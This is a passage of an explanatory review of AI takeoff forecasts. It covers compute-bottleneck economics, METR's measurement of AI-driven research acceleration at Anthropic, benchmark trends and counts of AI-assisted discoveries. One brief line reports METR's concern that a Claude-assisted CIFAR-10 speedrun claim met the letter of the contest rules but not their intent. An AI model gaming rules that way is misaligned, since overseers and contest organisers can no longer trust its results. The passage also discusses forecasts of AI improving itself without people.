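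Fisher and Severini are right about the broadest claims but go too far in treating the whole dispute as a matter of outlook. The AI Futures Project moved its date for the superhuman coder by about five years after correcting its model and revising its estimates, without needing a new philosophy of history. Fisher and Severini also report the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that AI which learns from human examples will do better than humans. That doubt was reasonable when they wrote in January 2025, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

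The sceptics' favourite precedent is the electric motor, which took about forty years to bring large productivity gains to American factories. A sceptic who concludes that AI will take as long makes the same mistake as Kokotajlo does with Cortés, generalising from one case without the conditions that produced it. The American delay came partly from old shafts and missing power stations. Japanese workshops with no shafts to replace electrified faster, and the spinning jenny brought large gains from its first version.

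The motor is also a precedent for only half of the takeoff story, the spread of AI through the rest of the economy. Factory owners had to buy motors from other firms and then rebuild around them, whereas an AI company that automates its own research can start using its new model the day training finishes. The forty-year delay is therefore weak evidence about how fast research could speed up inside a laboratory. It is better evidence about how fast AI will spread through hospitals, banks and government offices, which have old systems, regulations and staff to retrain. People who regard AI as a "normal technology" base their argument mainly on this slower spread.

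### Positions at the end of 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long interviewed people on both sides, and earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

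Mathematics is a recent and closely related precedent, since the same kind of system did the work. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, and mathematicians need few experiments, while AI researchers need a great deal of compute to find out whether an idea works. The analogy should hold best for the parts of AI research that give quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster, and less well for deciding which large training run to attempt.

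Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had also signed the essay that called full automation inevitable, which is compatible with expecting it to take a long time. Patel's forecast will have failed if AI has not matched the best AI researchers by the end of 2028. Erdil's median will take another twelve years to test, and the inevitability claim has no date.

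## Formal models: what happens when one input becomes abundant

Newman's objection to *AI 2027* rested on Amdahl's law, a simple rule about bottlenecks. Economists have a more general formula, in which an abundance of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. Several researchers have applied it to AI research, with AI labour as the abundant input and compute as the scarce one.

### One formula and one number

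Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is the compute used for experiments, and L is research labour, whether supplied by people or AI systems. The weight α measures how much the work depends on compute, and ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is one when ρ is zero. If ρ is negative, σ is below one, and the scarcer input limits the pace of improvement.

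Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1 with equal weights, and that labour then grows without limit while compute stays the same. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term shrinks towards zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is tiny, and output approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. A company with endless AI researchers could speed up its research at most 32 times. If ρ is −1, it could at most double the pace. This last case is Amdahl's law, under which a job can go no more than twice as fast when half of it stays at its old speed.

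| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

*Pace of research compared with today, with compute fixed and equal weights.*

The limit depends almost entirely on σ, rising from 2 when σ is 0.5 to 1,024 when σ is 0.91. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2 and about 100. Those estimates come from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI, for example, used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that acceleration from software alone would soon run out.

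### Reasons to expect a weaker limit

Davidson thinks borrowed estimates overstate how much of an obstacle compute will be. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of only about two. Automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The data also come from firms hiring more workers, while AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

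Studies that cover longer periods tend to find a ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people eventually invent methods suited to whichever input has become plentiful. American factory owners took about forty years to do this with electric motors. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. But finding out which new methods work may take experiments, which need the scarce input.

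A more specific argument is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the number of experiments grows along with the labour. A sceptic can answer that researchers learn much only from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that efficiency does not make those more plentiful. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so near-frontier experiments have become rarer, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it has the same weakness as Alexander's estimate, because research compute was growing in those years.

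Davidson also estimates ρ from the limit. He finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than ten times, given how much they could do to design smaller experiments and improve every part of the software. A limit above ten requires a ρ above −0.3, and he settles on a range from −0.2 to 0. The formula adds little here, since the chosen ρ restates a judgement about the limit. Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages of an explosion. That is roughly right on his range, although with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already 10 times faster at a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times faster at 0.

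He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as AI research raising effective training compute (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They start from an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

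improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, F is research effort, calculated from compute and labour with the constant-elasticity formula, and θ is a constant. λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. φ determines whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu then assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, so each improvement in A adds to the supply of labour.

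If σ is above one, progress explodes when φ and λ add up to more than one, which earlier studies had found possible. If σ is below one, the fixed compute limits F, and progress explodes only if φ alone is above one. But if φ were above one, ideas would get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of people would cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, so whether progress explodes depends mainly on σ.

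They estimated σ from how companies responded as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses over 1% more compute per researcher when that relative price falls by 1%, σ is above one. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, they got 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of compute. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute, as they would if researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra AI labour is useless without more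 experiments. The same spending records therefore support opposite forecasts, and the choice between them depends on how small an experiment can be and still be useful to researchers.

Both estimates are uncertain. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second calculation controls for training compute, which removes all the variation in research compute, so the estimate depends only on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

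The first estimate is also less certain than it seems. Calculating the price of compute in a different way lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper calls the results qualitatively similar, but they fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold that decides its question. The difference might not matter for a while, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 would still let research go more than 300 times as fast.

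A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still called the evidence on compute mixed. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of several AI companies. They found more support for an explosion in studies of diminishing returns, which estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, fully automated research accelerates, and if it is below one, research slows down. Estimates for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

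### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists apply the same arithmetic to national output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks are complements, so endless output from some of them cannot replace the others, and Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in shortest supply "weak links". Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Then output is multiplied by

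(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s is one half, this is the limit in the table above, written with σ instead of ρ. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so with a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only 2% richer. The gain is small because software's share is small, as with the farmland in Fogel's calculation for railways.

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does half of all paid work, worth about a third of national output. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in those tasks raises output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). With a σ of 0.75, output more than triples.

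Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. The share of national income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power had multiplied many times over. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them. But computers took on new tasks slowly, and if AI takes them on quickly, its owners' share of income could rise.

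Jones and Tonetti agree that the number of automated tasks matters more than how well machines do any of them. They calculate that if American firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. The calculation depends on which tasks firms automated and when, which they asked ChatGPT to estimate. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of at least 3.6, and the 87% figure would have little support.

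To project future growth, they let machines take over more tasks each year, in research as well as in production, so automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop describing the economy before then.

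Coey and the blogger Bayesian Investor both see weak links as the point of disagreement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that economists expect small effects from AI largely because they take these bottlenecks seriously. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work. The forecast is higher because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. Jones and Tonetti based the speed of automation in their model on the past, so their slow results are not evidence that AI will automate tasks slowly.

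Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software could still help a criminal attack the financial system.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task approach to AI research. Most earlier models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can match one excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

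Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Human researchers can do every task, and the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

Suppose that AI labour is unlimited on the tasks AI can do. People then work only on the rest, and research output cannot exceed

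L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers working alone and a is the automated share of tasks. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent 1/0.39, or about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is 2^2.56, or about 5.9 times the human level. If AI can do nine tenths, it is 10^2.56, or about 370 times. Jones and Tonetti's formula would give only about 3 for half the tasks. The difference arises because Tadepalli's researchers move from the automated tasks to the others, which doubles the number of people on each.

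If the company's AI systems can do only ten times as much work as its human staff, research output is about 4.3 times the human level with half the tasks automated and about 11 times with nine tenths automated. Eleven is the sum of ten units of AI labour and one unit of human labour. Greater capability cannot raise output further, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. Greater efficiency alone cannot keep raising output either, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the whole process.

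An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the limit that the human tasks impose. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings in each case the "returns", so both returns must be above one.

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07.

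The capability returns are harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The capability returns come to 3.45 after removing the part of the growth that came from extra compute.

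| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published estimates, and 49% exploded. That share depends on how wide a range one allows for each input, so, as Tadepalli says, it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that the return to efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations.

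The capability estimate is based on the lengths of only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour would cut the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, still above one. The efficiency estimate is more doubtful. Tadepalli averaged four measures, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year. The lowest comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, leaving a gain of about 2.6-fold that did not depend on scale.

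If the lowest measure is the right one for a company with fixed compute, the efficiency returns are about 0.1 and there is no explosion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also treats scale-dependent innovations as a compute bottleneck that earlier analyses ignored. But it adds that some of those analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting for this makes an explosion look more likely.

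The model also leaves out two scarce inputs: compute for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu were arguing about, and compute for training AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, lists both among four inputs that could run short. The other two, human labour and compute for running AI systems, are in Tadepalli's model. Adding the missing inputs would make an explosion harder to reach. Tadepalli names two other omissions that would make one easier to reach if corrected. In the model, AI never automates all of research, and an AI with better judgement than any person about what to try next counts only as more efficient.

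### How long each round takes

The time it takes to build each better model can also limit progress, as ideas and inputs can. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the usual equations obscure this limit. In most of them, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r, where A is the AI's ability, and any r above one sends A to infinity on a definite date. If the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, growth eventually outpaces any steady percentage rate, but A stays finite at every date.

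Growth can approach infinity on a definite date only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round took three months, a company would get only four a year, however much it gained from each. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, which is longer than the last step in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, at about two months. However, developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, so three months is not a fixed minimum.

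### When a scarce input stops being scarce

These calculations all hold σ and the weights fixed while one input grows enormously. The Industrial Revolution is the best argument against doing that. In England before 1600, the scarce input was land, which supplied food, animal feed, wool and most of the fuel. When the population grew, each worker had less land and wages fell. An economist of the time who put land into the constant-elasticity formula would have concluded that English growth had a low limit.

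In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860, which is still only about half a percent a year. Much of the rise in output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from the falling importance of land in production. Crafts's accounts of steam could not show this because they have no term for land.

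Coal shows most plainly how land came to matter less. A mine takes up little ground and can replace the wood from a large forest. In the formula, a change like this lowers the weight on the scarce input, and small changes in the weight have large effects. With a ρ of −0.2 and a weight of one half on compute, unlimited AI labour makes research 32 times faster. If researchers found methods that cut the weight to a quarter, the maximum speedup would be 4^5, or 1,024 times, and with a weight of a tenth it would be 100,000 times.

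AI, unlike the steam engine, could also help to find those methods. An AI system that does research can work on whatever is holding the research up, for example by designing experiments that need less compute or by improving the chips. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research starts an explosion even though some tasks stay hard to automate. But new chips arrive slowly, so this argument supports a takeoff within one year less strongly than one within ten.

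A long period of slow growth would not settle the matter either. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize examined the objection that automation will be too gradual for explosive growth. They calculated when growth would occur if full automation eventually multiplied world output by 100. The stronger the complementarity between tasks, the later most of the growth arrives, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's model gives a similar result. Ten slow years may therefore be the early part of a path that ends in very fast growth, but someone who expects explosive growth could say this after any number of slow years.

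The comparison with land also has limits. Bouscasse and colleagues measure how much less land came to matter, not why, and by their dates productivity had been growing for about two centuries before output took off. By Crafts's figures, steam cannot have caused most of the growth before 1830, though coal was heating houses long before it powered many mills. Britain also imported cotton and timber, in effect using other countries' land. One AI company can likewise buy compute from others, but the industry as a whole cannot.

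Companies' research spending could show whether compute remains the scarce complement to AI labour. If it does, companies will put a rising share of their research budgets into experiments as AI labour gets cheaper. If AI learns to do without much compute, that share will fall, as the importance of land did. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of the returns to research require figures on how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Much of this information exists only inside companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report it.

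## Measurements of AI research and case reports of AI discoveries

METR saw some of this private information between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI.

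### One company, before and after

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to the tests.

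METR could not hold other factors fixed in this comparison, because Anthropic's compute, staff and training methods all changed between the two periods, along with the AI its researchers used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

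Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The two organisations had already interpreted some of the same data differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

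Companies spend compute on experiments as well as on training, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in the compute for experiments accounts for much of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that purchase brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

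labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubled the amount of research labour and Anthropic doubled its research compute to match, the pace would double. The extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), a little under half of the gain.

Whether to credit AI with the extra compute depends on the question. Anthropic may have bought it only because AI made it worth buying. If so, an estimate of how much AI changed the company should include it, just as Crafts counted investment in railways towards steam's contribution. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion should leave the extra compute out, because it assumes that hardware stays fixed.

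Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, and that this rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks compute could run short later. But if research compute grew along with labour, the assessment cannot show what the labour would have done by itself. Even the harshest formula in the models of bottlenecks, in which unlimited labour could only double the pace, allows a gain of 1.46 times with about 2.7 times as much labour.

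METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By a "naive extrapolation", AI systems could be less than a year from improving themselves without people, though Mowshowitz notes that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. About a year of scores from one company, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, is too little evidence for such an exact date.

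### Developers with and without AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. This is compatible with METR's figure of twice the progress at Anthropic, because coding is only part of research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed in their forecast.

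In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey of how much people thought AI had helped them. The median respondent reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked, and their speed by three. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, since people use AI for some tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. It also gave reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

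A randomised trial does not rely on people's own estimates. In 2025 METR compared experienced open-source developers working on their own projects with and without AI tools, and found that the developers took 19% longer with the tools. Because the trial assigned access to AI at random, it isolated the effect of AI better than anything METR could do at Anthropic. The result is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025, and METR has struggled to repeat the trial. METR (2026) explained that by February 2026 developers expected so much help from AI that some stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks where they most wanted it. METR therefore thinks its newer estimate is probably a lower limit on how much AI helps. Donaldson and Hornbeck had the same difficulty finding a comparison group among American counties in 1890, because railways already reached almost all farmland.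 A trial of this kind also does not measure the effect of compute, because an individual developer fixing a program needs very little of it.

### Tests of finished models

METR's time horizons compare models, not companies or developers, by giving every model the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. In the original version, the horizon doubled about every four months. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article. But each new model combines more compute, better data and better methods, so we cannot tell from the trend which of these produced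 the gain or which might run short.

AI models improve most steadily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so progress is fastest where success is quick to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's update included some of this harder-to-check work. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

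### Judgement with compute held fixed

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came closest to testing the formal models' question of how far better research labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as choosing the data for training a language model. In each run, one AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and a second, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The researcher model could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also hired 24 human experts to work with the same coding model under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

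If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, doubling took 14 months.

The final scores show no such acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching results that an expert could reach, but the quality of their best results, whatever compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most followed a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none introduced a new part. The experts' submissions introduced none either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent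 much.

One of their experiments varied only the amount of thinking. Opus 5.0 used its compute more efficiently when it reasoned for longer between experiments, so extra labour did partly replace compute. The longest setting was 1.38 times as efficient as the next longest, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. Tests like this could eventually measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. This one covers a far smaller increase in labour than the thousandfold increases in the models, where the assumed elasticity matters most.

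Dividing the work between two models does not seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when a second copy did the coding.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models are improving at the related skill of predicting an experiment's score in advance, which saves compute by letting researchers skip experiments with obvious outcomes. On 1,173 experiments, they had closed half the gap between the error from predicting that the last score would repeat and the smallest error that random variation allows. At the current rate, they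 would not close 90% of it until about October 2030, a much slower trend than the three-month doubling.

The problems also suited the models because each gave quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems that drop could be chance. Real AI research needs far more than one chip, and someone has to choose the problem first. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the AI Futures Project's model, its estimated chance that better research taste alone would set off an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on one chip.

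Two other studies tested how well models choose what to work on, and the models did worse there. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed models only the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell well behind on specific methods. Both studies take human choices as the standard, so a model with a good idea that nobody else had thought of would score lower for it.

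### Counting discoveries

Test scores measure what models can do, but an invention's effect also depends on how people use it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the rate of discovery in several fields has changed since January 2026, using counts that run to that summer.

| Field | Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
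| Software security | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Software security | Flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers posted online each month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Algorithms | Yearly gain in playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points | No sign of a change |

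METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms. Serious flaws have grown more slowly than flaws overall. Twelve of the 15 cURL reports that credited AI were in the lowest class of severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has also grown much more slowly than the number reported.

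Algorithms matter most for a takeoff because a software intelligence explosion requires better ones. METR examined public contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. Entrants have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, and only a small share of that came from the five contributions credited to AI. METR calls this a puzzle because companies often announce that AI has made their software more efficient. The companies may be keeping most of their discoveries secret, or spending less on public contests than on finding security flaws.

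This is a comparison over time across whole fields, so compute, money and the number of people searching all changed together. It can show that a field has sped up, but not what limits a field that has not.

### Who made the discovery

Counts like METR's also depend on how people record AI's part in a discovery, and these records can overstate or understate it. Of the 15 cURL reports that credited AI, 14 named the finder's employer, an AI security company, rather than the method. At OpenSSL, METR could confirm AI's part in 18 of the 39 flaws, and another 9 came from finders with links to AI whose method nobody had verified. Microsoft's records may understate AI's part. By August the company was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, but only 26 of the 1,927 reports mentioned AI, and finders may have used it without saying so. METR also suggests that fear may have led people to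 spend more on ordinary searches, in which case AI would have indirectly caused some discoveries that were made without it.

Credit in mathematics is more specific. METR checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so nobody could pick problems to suit the models. Between January and mid-August 2026, AI helped to solve three of them. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, and OpenAI's Astra model settled half of another. Two of the three credits name both a person and a model, and the credits alone do not show which of them had the idea.

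METR calls these three solutions weak evidence of acceleration, because the lists are short. Mathematicians had been solving just under two of Green's problems a year since 2019. The number of solutions to the much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős rose more clearly in 2026, with many credited to AI. But that number had already risen in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for the earlier rise. METR's dates are also rough, because it used the year of the paper cited for each solution.

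METR quotes several developers who say their systems needed very little expert help. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked its Claude Mythos Preview model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. The company Hiverge made a similar claim about its record in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Its system cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which METR does not consider outstandingly large by the contest's past standards. The contest has not acknowledged a later claim of 1.83 seconds, which involved a Claude Fable model, and METR notes a concern that the system followed the letter of the rules but not their intent.

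METR points out that even when a prompt is short, people may have used expertise to choose the problem, train the model or check the answer. In one of its examples, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. The employee did not need to know any number theory, but mathematicians had spent more than a century establishing that the problem was worth working on.

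## AI in use: workplaces, schools and institutions

A model that can do a job affects the economy only once somebody uses it for that job. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases a forecast on this point. It separates invention (a new method or model), application (a product that uses it) and diffusion (the product's spread to the places that could use it). A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives an example from law. One company trains a better language model, another turns it into a legal research tool, and then someone has to persuade law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that most advances up to 2025 were inventions and that diffusion had hardly begun. In slides on the argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

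Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident that AI will continue to spread slowly in work where mistakes do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for example, overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Regulators also review medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk AI. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor forecast resembles the electric motor's forty-year delay in American factories.

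The gap between two forecasts in a survey of AI researchers is poor evidence about how long AI takes to spread into use. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but expected full automation of labour only in 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that the second date also requires economic deployment. But respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the 69-year gap shows how much the wording of a question can change a forecast.

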